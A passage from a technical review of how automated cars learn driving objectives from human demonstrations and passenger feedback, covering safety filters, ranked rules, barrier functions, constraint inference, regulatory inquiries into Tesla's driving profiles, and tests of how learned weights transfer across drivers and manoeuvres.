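There seems to have been no large direct replication, but several later experiments address the same question. *MAVERIC* (2023) describes a method for personalising automated driving, and some of its participants again preferred other styles to a car that mimicked their own. More conscientious participants tended to want a car that drove more cautiously than they did. But those who drove fast may have preferred a more aggressive car, which would contradict earlier findings that aggressive drivers want a relatively less aggressive one.

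*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) is a simulator study of a car's position in its lane when there is oncoming traffic, which a motorway driver never has to consider. Some participants wanted a car that drove like them, but the majority preferred a passive style that adapted to the traffic. Afterwards, 47% said they had clearly noticed general differences between the styles, 50% said they had noticed them only partly, and 3% not at all.

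What passengers notice about a car's driving also depends on what happens during the ride and what they expect. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 people rode in a simulated car that drove either calmly or dynamically. Everyone identified the style correctly when the ride included a pedestrian, but seven people got it wrong when it didn't. One participant experienced an identical ride as more aggressive after learning that the dynamic style was the more aggressive one. Facial expressions did not reveal when people felt unsafe, so a car can't use them to infer passengers' preferences.

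Some things matter to passengers that hardly affect drivers, such as motion sickness. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a controller on three invented passengers. One of them, called Bob, scores each moment of a ride as

score = speed − 2 × abs(acceleration) − 3 × abs(sideways acceleration) − 4 × motion sickness

Another passenger, Zoey, has a preference that changes abruptly when motion sickness passes a threshold, which tests how well a smooth weighted objective can approximate it. These passengers are test cases, so they don't show how common such preferences are. But recordings of Bob's driving would not reveal the last term if he never feels sick when he drives himself.

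### Correcting the weights by asking

One remedy is to keep the objective learned from demonstrations as a starting point and correct it with passengers' answers. The program shows someone two rides, A and B, and asks which is better. The usual formula for the answer is noisily rational choice with only two candidates:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(w · f(A)) / (exp(w · f(A)) + exp(w · f(B)))

For example, if A scores one point more than B, this probability is 73%. The program fits the weights to the answers much as it fits them to recordings, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting weights.

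Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's demonstrations gave a weight of 0.5 for each m/s of speed and −1.5 for front risk. Ride A is 2 m/s faster than ride B, but its front risk is 0.5 instead of 0.1. A then scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points more, so the predicted chance that the person chooses it is 60%. But as a passenger, the person chooses B in 80% of such comparisons. This could be because they mind short gaps much more as a passenger than as a driver, or because they dislike going fast as a passenger. A weight of about −6 on front risk or about −0.4 on speed would each explain the choices if the other weight stayed the same.

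Further comparisons can separate the two explanations if the program chooses them well. If two rides go at the same speed and differ only in front risk, the first passenger would pick the safer one 92% of the time and the second 65%, so a few dozen answers would tell the passengers apart. Traffic recordings rarely contain such pairs because speed and gaps change together, but a simulator can produce them on demand.

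Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, argues that a comparison carries far less information than a demonstration because the answer is only A or B. The method therefore adds a follow-up question about which feature mattered most. In tests with simulated users whose true weights were known, this recovered the weights faster than comparisons alone, even when some of the answers about features were wrong. In a test with people, most participants preferred the driving learned with the extra question.

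Preferences can also change during a single encounter. In one of Basu's examples, a passenger first wants to let another car merge, gets frustrated by how it behaves, and then wants to overtake it. A program that handles each comparison separately would treat this change as inconsistency. Basu instead uses a series of linked comparisons, from which the program learns two sets of weights and how the passenger moves between them.

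### What passengers cannot report

Such answers can correct the weights on comfort, speed and visible gaps, but they reveal almost nothing about rare danger. If one style of lane change ends in a crash once in 10,000 times and another once in a million, a passenger who experiences each style 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing no crash even with the more dangerous one. If that style is a little smoother, the passenger will probably prefer it.

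Showing people a crash in a simulator doesn't help much in working out how large a penalty they place on collisions. Nearly everyone will choose the ride without the crash, and any sufficiently large penalty explains that choice. Recordings without collisions cause the same problem. In one of Basu's tests, the learned weights varied widely between participants for keeping to the lane centre and staying away from the road edge, but were very similar for speed and for avoiding collisions. Agreement that collisions are bad does not determine how much extra risk a faster journey is worth.

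A researcher could ask people directly, for example, whether they would accept an extra one-in-a-million risk of a crash to arrive a minute earlier. But people find such small probabilities hard to judge, and the answer would come only from the person who gains the minute, not from the driver behind, who shares the risk.

### Driving style as a product setting

Some developers leave the choice of style to the user. *STAGE* (2026) learns from comparisons to rate how aggressive a piece of driving is, and lets the user set the level with a slider, where zero is regular driving, negative values are conservative and positive values are aggressive. The researchers collected the driving data in a simulator because very aggressive driving in real cars might be dangerous.

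Tesla already sells cars with selectable driving styles as part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. These styles are product settings, not published objectives inferred from human driving, so they are not evidence of what drivers want. However, they show what can happen when a company offers drivers a choice that conflicts with traffic law.

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because of a function called "rolling stop". According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the function let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. The driver had to enable it in the profile settings, and it worked only if visibility was good, the car detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians, and every road at the junction had a speed limit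 of 30 mph or less. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that drivers had to opt in to the "Assertive" mode to use rolling stops, but InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* describes them in the "Average" mode as well.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function, but after two meetings with the regulator it disabled the function through a software update. It did so even though many human drivers roll through empty junctions and these owners had chosen a setting that allowed it.

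The current settings mainly concern speed and lane changes. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, lists five profiles. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill uses the slower lanes, Standard matches the flow of traffic, and Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often. Mad Max is faster than Hurry and changes lanes even more often. The release notes copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* add that more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed.

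On 24 October 2025, the regulator said it was seeking information from Tesla about its "Mad Max" driver assistance mode. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) cites drivers' social media reports that cars in this mode could exceed posted speed limits. The regulator added that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

This inquiry is separate from a formal investigation that began on 7 October, before the questions about Mad Max. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.88 million cars and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. The most common allegations were driving through red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA did not name speeding among the violations, although it said it may consider other kinds. The document does not link the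 incidents to a particular driving profile, and they look more like failures to recognise or obey signals than effects of an aggressive style.

Consumer complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by 3 December, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The agency later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer, as Ott reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. The timeline to mid-October 2026 in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* lists no recall or upgrade from this investigation. The upgrade it lists for March 2026 belongs to a separate investigation into how FSD copes with poor visibility.

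US regulators are also looking at whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed speed limits near schools, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that the agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation. If it does, it cannot cite a human driver's responsibility, as it did with Mad Max.

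### Arguments for and against human-like driving

The main argument for human-like driving is that other road users have to guess what the automated car will do. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people encountered simulated automated cars at an on-ramp. One participant thought that the car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another complained of abrupt speed changes. Some responded by keeping a larger distance or waiting for the other car to act. These comments support the case for predictability, but they came from a few participants and concern particular controllers.

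Others in the same study described the automated cars as aggressive or reckless. Copying human drivers would fix that only if the designers left aggressive drivers out of the data.

Supporters also expect fewer rear-end collisions if automated cars brake and merge as people expect. Schwarting and colleagues cite Californian crash data with a high share of rear-end collisions, which fits this expectation but is weak evidence for it. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. If an automated car avoids 50 of the other crashes over the same distance but none of these 30, rear-end collisions rise from 30% to 60% of crashes, although the car is hit no more often than human drivers were. A fair test would compare rear-end collisions per kilometre for the same car driving in two styles in similar traffic.

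The evidence about how people actually drive is firmer, and it supports the case against copying them. A car that kept the short gaps common on German motorways would be predictable but would leave little room for error. Passengers may also not want this, if the preference for defensive driving in the small simulator study holds more widely.

Neither argument determines every part of a car's driving style. A car could signal and move over as people do, where familiar behavior helps other drivers, but choose longer gaps than people do. The passenger could adjust comfort and speed within limits that the designers set.

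## Adding safety limits to a learned objective

Recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no emergencies, so designers have to set most of the safety limits on a learned objective themselves. They can remove dangerous options before the objective ranks the rest, or build the limits into the objective or its training. Removing options gives the clearest guarantee, because the vehicle can't choose a removed option, however highly the objective would score it.

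### Filters in the Karlsruhe method

In the Karlsruhe method, the RSS check rules out moving into a gap that is too short, and the learned weights cannot override it. If the car loses its safe distance halfway through a lane change, it moves back at up to 0.8 m/s while braking. Wang and colleagues argue that a car which follows RSS should at least not be blamed for a crash, but whether this holds depends on the parameters. They assume that an automated car reacts in 0.4 seconds, whereas Lin and colleagues cite an average of about 0.83 seconds from trials in California. At 120 km/h, with the braking values used earlier, the slower reaction raises the safe distance from 31 to 49 metres. A filter set for the faster reaction would therefore let a car with the slower one into gaps up to 18 metres too short.

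The check also misses some dangers, such as when two vehicles in the simulation entered the same lane from opposite sides. Wang and colleagues write that their rule does not cover this case and that it is unclear which driver would be to blame.

For merging, Wang and colleagues also tested a risk limit that discards every gap with an estimated chance of emergency braking above 20%. The vehicle then uses the learned score to choose among the remaining gaps. The example below compares two gaps using the learned merging weights in their corrected order (0.5 for speed, −1 for completion time, 0.05 for success and −0.7 for risk). The feature values are invented, and comfort and politeness are the same for both gaps.

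| | Ahead of the van | Behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Completion time | 0.544 | 0.709 |
| Success | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Risk | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Weighted sum | −0.20 | −0.26 |

Without the limit, the car heads for the gap ahead of the van, because the time it saves outweighs a one-in-four chance of emergency braking. The limit rules out that gap, so the car merges behind the van. To get the same result without the limit, a designer would have to strengthen the weight on risk from −0.7 to about −1, which would also change decisions between gaps that are both fairly safe.

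In dense simulated traffic, the limit reduced fall-backs from 22 to 11 in 1,000 merges and raised the average merging time from 6.21 to 6.58 seconds. Some of the difference could be chance because the counts are so small, but fall-backs also dropped from 19 to 9 in lighter traffic. The limit hardly restricts ordinary driving. Wang and colleagues seem to have found a risk above 20% in only 3.9% of human merging decisions, though their wording is ambiguous.

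The limit guarantees less than the RSS check does because it applies to a simulated risk. If the simulated drivers yield more readily than real ones, a gap with a true risk of 40% can pass. Even with accurate simulated drivers, an estimate from 500 simulations will by chance put a gap with a true risk of 21% at 20% or lower about three times in ten. If every gap exceeds the limit, the car heads for the last one, however risky it is.

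A safety limit also cannot restore options that the car has already lost. In another test, the car started in the leftmost of three lanes and had to reach an exit. When it started 200 metres before the end of the exit, the limit reduced fall-backs only from 37 to 36 in 1,000 runs. When it started 500 metres before the end, the limit reduced them from five to three. Planning the exit earlier therefore reduced fall-backs far more than the limit did.

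### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a learned planner with a safety filter that the automated-driving company Motional has used on public roads. The researchers trained it on about 556 hours of city driving in Las Vegas by a skilled human driver. They left out scenes with lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn how to follow other vehicles. The study is useful here because they tested the same planner with and without its filter.

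DriveIRL typically generates 50 to 150 paths along its route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter simulates the car following each path for one second and then braking at 2.5 m/s², while all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². It keeps the path only if the car would always stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead. A neural network trained by maximum entropy IRL then scores the remaining paths. A path that passes the filter leaves the car with a safe way to stop, provided that the other vehicles brake no harder than assumed.

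Real drivers can brake more than twice as hard as the assumed 3.5 m/s². However, the filter also assumes that the car itself brakes gently, so the car can brake harder if necessary. When both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the check requires a gap of at least 35 metres for steady following. From that distance, the car could still stop in time behind a vehicle braking at 10 m/s² if it braked much harder than planned. At 120 km/h, the same check would require about 110 metres, so a highway version would need different values.

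Phan-Minh and colleagues tested DriveIRL in 3,000 recorded scenes in which the other road users replayed their original movements. The second row of the table gives results for the same planner with the filter switched off, and the third gives results for the intelligent driver model.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.971 |
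| DriveIRL without filter | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.986 |
| Intelligent driver model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.987 |

The filter reduced collisions and tailgating, but the car made slightly less progress. Some collisions remained, possibly because replayed vehicles do not react and can run into a car that drives more slowly than the original driver did.

Filtering the training examples had a larger effect. Like the planner of Rosbach and colleagues, DriveIRL treats the generated path closest to the human's as the driver's choice. It normally removes possibly unsafe paths before making this match. In a separate test without this filter, the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 3.6% and the tailgating rate from 1.5% to 4.9%. Apparently, the closest path can be unsafe even when the human's path was not, and the network then learns to prefer such paths.

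On the Strip itself, the car drove 8.8 of 11 miles autonomously without the filter. The operator took over in areas where takeover was mandatory, such as construction zones, and twice because the car did something undesirable. With the filter, the car drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles autonomously, and the operator took over only in the mandatory areas. This is encouraging but proves little, because even if the filter had made no difference, a drive of 6.9 miles would have passed without an undesirable manoeuvre about one time in five.

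### Penalties and ranked rules

Instead of adding a separate filter, a designer can make the objective subtract points for breaking a safety requirement. Suppose a car is behind a truck at 120 km/h and the RSS distance is 31 metres. If the car pulled out, it would be only 25 metres behind the next vehicle in the left lane. The objective gives one point for each second saved and subtracts two points for each metre short of the RSS distance, so the penalty for pulling out 6 metres too close is 12 points.

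| Time saved by pulling out | Score for pulling out | Score for staying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | −7 | 0 | Stay |
| 15 s | 3 | 0 | Pull out |
| 60 s | 48 | 0 | Pull out |

The gap is equally dangerous in all three rows. Even if the penalty is raised to 20 points per metre, saving two minutes is enough to justify pulling out, and a slow truck on a long climb could delay a car by that much. Penalties for crashes have the same weakness. If a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 points and pulling out has a 1% chance of ending in one, the expected penalty is 10 points, so saving 15 seconds is enough to justify it. This also applies to the fixed collision weight of −10 that Huang and colleagues used.

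A finite penalty can work as an absolute limit if the possible gain is bounded. For example, if a planner looks only 12 seconds ahead and the benefits within that time can never exceed 20 points, a fixed penalty of 21 points for any violation will always outweigh them. But the designer has to know that bound, and a penalty per metre would still allow small violations. Very large penalties can also ruin a policy that learns by trial and error, as the benchmark results below show.

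Ranking the requirements removes the need to choose an exchange rate between them. In a rulebook, the designer ranks rules by priority, and the planner compares options on the most important rule first, moving to the next only if there is a tie. For example, the first rule might be to avoid collisions, the second to keep a safe distance, and the last to maximise the learned objective. Pulling out now leaves the car six metres too close, while waiting for the next gap and staying behind the truck both keep a safe distance. The second rule therefore eliminates pulling out, even if it would save an hour, and the planner uses the learned objective to choose between the other two.

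Ranking still produces a choice when every option breaks a rule. If another car cuts in ten metres ahead, no manoeuvre can restore the safe distance immediately, so a simple filter would remove every option and need a separate fall-back. A planner that ranks the options picks the one with the smallest violation, usually braking.

If the first rule is to minimise the chance of a collision, the learned objective matters only when two manoeuvres are equally risky, which is rare because every manoeuvre carries some risk. A car that could reduce the chance of a collision from 2 in a billion to 1 in a billion would have to do so, even if this meant staying behind a truck for an hour. The designer therefore has to treat all risks below some threshold as equal, and choosing that threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable. A ranked rule makes this decision visible and keeps the learned weights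 from changing it.

### Barrier functions and safety-aware IRL

A control barrier function is a formula, h, that measures how far a situation is from danger. According to *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function* (2022), it has to meet three conditions. It must be zero or positive in every starting situation and negative in every dangerous one. And whenever h is zero or positive, the car's action must satisfy

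(h(next) − h(now)) / Δt + α(h(now)) ≥ 0

where Δt is the time between steps. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows, so it limits how fast the car may approach danger.

Suppose a car has to stay at least 30 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Let h be the gap in metres minus 30, and suppose the gap may shrink at no more than α(h) = 0.5 × h metres per second. At a gap of 40 metres, h is 10 and the gap may shrink at up to 5 m/s. At 32 metres, it may shrink at only 1 m/s, and at 30 metres it may not shrink at all. With time steps of a tenth of a second, each step can use up at most 5% of the remaining margin, so the car never crosses the limit. *Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025) states the general result that if the car is in a safe state and its action meets the condition, the next state is also safe.

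This works only if such an action exists. If the gap is 30 metres and the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the car cannot stop the gap from shrinking, because it needs time to react. A usable barrier function therefore has to include both speeds, the reaction time and the braking limits, much as the RSS distance does. Udatha, Lyu and Dolan (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging* that it also needs a good model of how the car moves. They use probabilities to allow for errors in that model, so their method offers at best a high probability of safety.

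*Safety-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Highway Autonomous Driving* (Li, Wagner and Wang, 2021) uses a barrier function while the program is learning a reward. Li and colleagues reason that IRL can infer the importance of safety only from the demonstrations. In ordinary adversarial IRL, the discriminator classifies driving by whether it looks human. Li and colleagues first train a network, called a safety critic, to estimate how likely an action is to remain safe, using the barrier function as a guide. The discriminator then uses this estimate too, and an extra term in its training penalizes high rewards for risky actions.

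Safe adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (S-AIRL) had a collision rate 32.6% lower than ordinary adversarial IRL and imitated the demonstrations equally well. The tests took place in a highway simulator where, according to Li's project page on S-AIRL, the other cars followed the intelligent driver model and MOBIL. About two of every three collisions still occurred, which is far too many for a car that relies on this method alone.

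The remaining collisions are not surprising, because the method does not enforce the barrier condition while the car drives. The barrier function influences the policy indirectly, through the critic and then the reward. Each step is a learned approximation, so the mathematical guarantee does not carry over to the policy. The method can make a learned reward less dangerous, but the car would still need a filter that checks its actions on the road.

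### Inferring the limits from demonstrations

The methods so far require someone to write down the safety limits. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is designed to infer them from demonstrations. It assumes that the reward is known and searches for the limits that kept the demonstrator from earning more of it.

For example, suppose that the reward depends only on speed. A program that pursues it will drive right up to slower vehicles before changing lanes. If the demonstrators never came within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, the program learns to treat shorter distances as forbidden and trains a new policy under that limit. It then compares the new policy with the demonstrations, adjusts the limit and repeats until the policy matches the demonstrations.

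The program has to assume a known reward because different combinations of rewards and limits can explain the same driving. For the same reason, it looks for the smallest set of limits that explains the driving. But if the assumed reward is wrong, the limits will be wrong too. For example, if the reward contained only speed, drivers who stay 40 metres behind the car ahead because they find it relaxing would appear to obey a 40-metre rule.

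Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested four methods on highway scenes built from the highD recordings. One task had a speed limit of 40 m/s and the other a minimum distance of 20 metres. They trained artificial drivers with the true limits to provide the demonstrations, because nobody knows which limits the recorded drivers had in mind. The table shows how often the policies each method produced broke the limit in 100 runs, and the average reward they collected before any violation.

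| Method | Broke speed limit | Reward, speed task | Broke distance limit | Reward, distance task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties added to the reward | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier of allowed actions | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum entropy, single estimate | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Range of plausible limits | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The first method subtracts a very large penalty directly from the reward whenever an action appears forbidden. It had the fewest violations but drove so badly that Liu and colleagues use it to warn against this approach. Their own method, in the last row, considers many limits that could explain the demonstrations and is designed to stay within all of them. It still broke the distance limit in almost a third of the runs. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fewer violations and higher rewards than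 earlier methods on the same two tasks.

Recovering the 20-metre distance limit perfectly would not have made the car safe on a motorway. At 120 km/h, 20 metres gives a headway of 0.6 seconds and is well short of the 31 metres that RSS requires even for a car that reacts quickly. The benchmark measures whether a program can find a limit, but the quality of the limit depends on the demonstrators.

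Real drivers break rules, so their demonstrations can contain violations. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this on a simulated running robot, adding random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. As the share rose, the learned policies broke the limit more often. The maximum entropy method performed best, but it also did much worse at 80%. Random errors are also easier to recognise than human habits, because if most drivers in a lane follow too closely, the data contain no sign that this is an error.

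More data can make an inferred limit looser. If the program sets the limit at the shortest gap in its data, additional drivers can lower the limit but never raise it. Ignoring the shortest 5% of gaps makes the limit more stable, but not necessarily safe. In the left lanes of the two-lane German motorways that UDV filmed, 28% of gaps were under one second, so a limit set this way would still be under one second.

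Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, show how closely such a limit can follow personal habits. They recorded four people in a driving simulator and estimated each person's minimum distance as the median of that person's shortest gaps, so about half of those gaps must be shorter than the "minimum". One of the four was a trained test driver who deliberately drove at the car's limits. This method is sensible for personalising a car, but it would be a poor way to decide how much room the car must leave. Menner and colleagues treat the result as a soft target, and the underlying planner provides collision avoidance separately.

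Inferred limits can also be too strict. Drivers almost never use the hard shoulder, so a program may treat it as forbidden, although it can be the best place to go when the car breaks down. Designers still have to decide which behaviors are missing from the data because they break a rule and which are missing only because drivers rarely need them.

More recently, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) try to learn a barrier function in the same way. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* restricts the rewards that IRL may consider to barrier functions. The expert data need no labels for safe and unsafe states, and the learned function also worked for unsafe states that the expert never entered. That would address a major gap in highway recordings, which contain near-crashes but hardly any crashes. However, the method was tested on a simulated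 navigation task, and a barrier learned from demonstrators who habitually drive too close could still be in the wrong place.

### Imitation combined with simulated danger

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, can supply the dangerous situations that recordings lack, because a simulated car can crash as often as the program needs to learn what causes crashes. At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, using more than 100,000 miles of city driving in San Francisco. No highway study seems to have examined the combination at a comparable scale.

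Their program maximises

expected reward + λ × log-probability of the human actions

where λ determines how strongly it imitates people. The reward concerns only safety. It is zero when the car is at least one metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and it falls as the car gets closer. At 0.4 metres from another vehicle, for example, it is −0.6. The researchers did not have to write down what good driving looks like in general, because imitation supplies that. In common situations, both parts guide the program, and in situations that the recordings rarely contain, the reward has more influence.

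Lu and colleagues also selected difficult scenes for training. A separate network estimated how likely each scene was to lead to a collision or near miss if Waymo's planner drove it again, and the program trained on the top 10%. The failure rate below is the share of ten-second scenes in which the car hit something or left the road. Progress is the distance the car covered along the route relative to the human driver's distance.

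| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination reduced failures by 38% compared with the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes, it made less progress than that method and had no fewer failures, though the difference in failures was within the variation between training runs. The combination therefore seems to trade some performance in ordinary driving for better behaviour in dangerous scenes.

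Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method and found that the types of failure also differed. The combination clipped other objects 8 times, compared with 16 for imitation alone, and left the road 2 times instead of 8. But in 15 cases another vehicle ran into the car after it had departed from the recorded path, compared with 6 for imitation. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake for a car that was slower than the original. Some of these crashes would probably not happen in real traffic. In another seven failures, the combination entered another lane wrongly or merged badly, while imitation alone had no failures of this kind. This is a concern for highway driving because a program that trains among vehicles that never react cannot learn how people respond when it merges.

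The safety reward is a penalty, so other parts of the objective can outweigh it. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car covered much more of the route without a major loss of safety. A large one made the car perform worse. They chose the balance between imitation and reward by experiment, and the method does not guarantee that this balance will work in a new situation.

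*Certificated Actor-Critic* replaces part of this balancing by training in stages. It first learns a policy from a safety reward based on a barrier function, then limits later changes to ones small enough to keep the policy safe under the assumptions of the proof. This resembles a ranked rule that puts safety before other goals. However, the method is for robot navigation, where a barrier function is easier to write down than in traffic with human drivers. Lu and colleagues suggest making safety an explicit constraint and training among simulated road users that react. They also note that a separate fall-back layer could check each action on the road, regardless of what their program learned in training.

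## Tests of transfer to other drivers, manoeuvres and roads

The weights in a learned objective come from particular drivers in particular traffic, even though a safety filter added on top can enforce the same minimum distance on every road. Researchers have tested learned objectives on data increasingly different from the training data, from other seconds of the same drive to roads with a different layout. The results look good on data similar to the training data and weaken as the differences grow. Most of these tests measure how closely a program matches a recorded path, which is little evidence of safety.

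### The same driver, seconds later

The easiest test uses the same driver and the same road. When Huang and colleagues applied a driver's weights to held-back pieces of the drive, the error rose by 31%, which they describe as "only a marginal decline". This figure understates the error to expect on new driving, because the held-back pieces overlap heavily with those used for fitting.

Cutting 50 five-second pieces evenly from a 60-second track means starting a new piece every 1.1 seconds, so each piece shares 3.9 seconds with the next. If 35 of the 50 pieces are picked at random for training, a test piece from the middle of the drive has a 92% chance that at least one of its immediate neighbours is a training piece. The chance that it shares no driving with the training data is less than one in 100,000. A five-second lane change appears, whole or in part, in about nine pieces, typically six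 for training and three for testing.

A cleaner split would train on the first 40 seconds, discard the next five and test on the last 15. Each driver would then provide only three separate test pieces, but 100 drivers would still provide 300.

Kim and colleagues avoided the overlap in their highway game by holding out four of the 22 traffic scenarios entirely. They chose these four before any evaluation, so they could not pick favourable scenarios afterwards. They also balanced the held-out scenarios against the rest on how often participants succeeded, crashed or ran out of fuel, so the test traffic was about as difficult as the training traffic. This is good practice for measuring prediction, but it makes the test of transfer less demanding. A harder test would train on the scenarios with few crashes and test on those with many.

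### Other drivers on the same road

Splitting the data by vehicle removes the overlap and tests the weights on new drivers. In *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018) split 134 merges on Interstate 80 this way, training on 80 whole tracks and testing on the other 54. All the merges come from the same ramp, however, so the test cannot separate drivers' preferences from the ramp's effect on their behaviour.

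Huang and colleagues' test of shared weights is closer to a test on new drivers than their test of personal weights. They learned the shared weights from 20 vehicles and tested them on 100, but did not say whether the 100 included the original 20. If so, a fifth of the test drivers had also supplied training data. Mistakes in the model affected the error much more with shared weights than with personal weights.

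| Version of the method | Error, personal weights | Error, shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.066 m | 2.681 m |
| Effect on others left out of the objective | 2.199 m | 3.410 m |
| Other vehicles don't react to the car | 2.145 m | 3.174 m |

Leaving out the effect on others raised the error by 6% with personal weights and by 27% with shared ones. Freezing the other vehicles raised it by 4% and 18%, respectively. One likely reason for the smaller increases with personal weights is that distortions in the remaining weights can compensate for a missing feature, but only while the vehicles and gaps in the test are nearly the same as in training. If so, the overlap between training and test traffic in the personal test hides faults that would appear on a car's next drive.

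Huang and colleagues also learned the weights using forecasts of the surrounding traffic instead of its recorded movements. The test error rose slightly with personal weights, from 2.316 to 2.354 metres, but by 16% with shared weights, from 2.722 to 3.158 metres. They describe performance in testing as similar, which is true only of the personal weights.

### From merging to exits

A driver leaving a motorway, like one joining from an on-ramp, has to reach a particular lane within a limited distance. Wang and colleagues therefore used their merging weights, without retraining, in the exit test mentioned earlier, where the car starts in the leftmost of three lanes. The table compares the learned policy with the closest-gap rule and gives the number of fall-backs to emergency braking per 1,000 manoeuvres.

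| Manoeuvre | Closest gap | Learned policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, dense traffic | 181 | 22 | 88% |
| Merging, lighter traffic | 124 | 19 | 85% |
| Exit, from 500 m | 24 | 5 | 79% |
| Exit, from 200 m | 73 | 37 | 49% |

The learned policy still did better on the new manoeuvre, although its advantage shrank and the test required a change to the program's internal simulation. On a ramp, the lane ends and waiting becomes dangerous, while a car in the left lane of a motorway can carry on indefinitely. Wang and colleagues therefore made the simulation treat the car's lane as ending just far enough ahead for the car to stop by braking at 2 m/s², which is 156 metres at 25 m/s. This is a legitimate way to use an objective, since the facts about the road change and the preferences stay the same. But it also means that the researchers made the exit resemble a merge before testing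 whether weights learned from merging would work on it.

The test's geometry leaves little room for good decisions. The car can move sideways at no more than 0.8 m/s. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, it needs about 11 seconds to cross the two and a half lane widths to the exit lane, and both policies averaged between 11.5 and 12.1 seconds. A car that starts 200 metres before the end must average less than about 66 km/h to reach the exit lane in time. Many of the 37 fall-backs may therefore be due more to the late start than to the choice of gap. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many cars missed the exit, so a policy that gave up early could look safe.

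A more direct test would have been possible, because the exiD recordings contain real exits. If weights fitted to merges describe what drivers want when they must reach a particular lane, those weights should predict which gaps exiting drivers chose about as well as weights fitted to exits do.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues fitted merging and free lane changes separately because they thought people might weigh the features differently. The two sets of weights differed widely, which is a reason to doubt that one set serves every manoeuvre. Suppose that moving left would improve a car's speed feature by 0.10, raise its risk of emergency braking by 0.02 and lower the speed feature of the worst-off neighbour by 0.05, with everything else equal.

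| | Merging weights | Lane-change weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +0.050 | +0.018 |
| Risk | −0.014 | −0.007 |
| Neighbour's speed | −0.005 | −0.050 |
| Total | +0.031 | −0.039 |
| Decision | Move left | Stay |

Someone has to decide which set applies, and some lane changes are both free and compulsory. A driver in the left lane who wants to exit in two kilometres must change lanes eventually but doesn't have to do it yet. If the program switches sets at a fixed distance from the exit, the car could refuse a gap and then take an equally good one a second later.

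Wu and colleagues also obtained different weights for different kinds of driving. With the weight on acceleration along the road set to 1, the weight on jerk was 0.363 when cars drove freely through a roundabout and 0.007 when they were merging into one. Drivers may care less about smoothness when they have to fit in with somebody else. But the two sets of weights come from different roundabouts and the features are scaled differently, so the fifty-fold difference in the jerk weight need not reflect an equally large difference in what drivers want.

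### Letting the weights change with the situation

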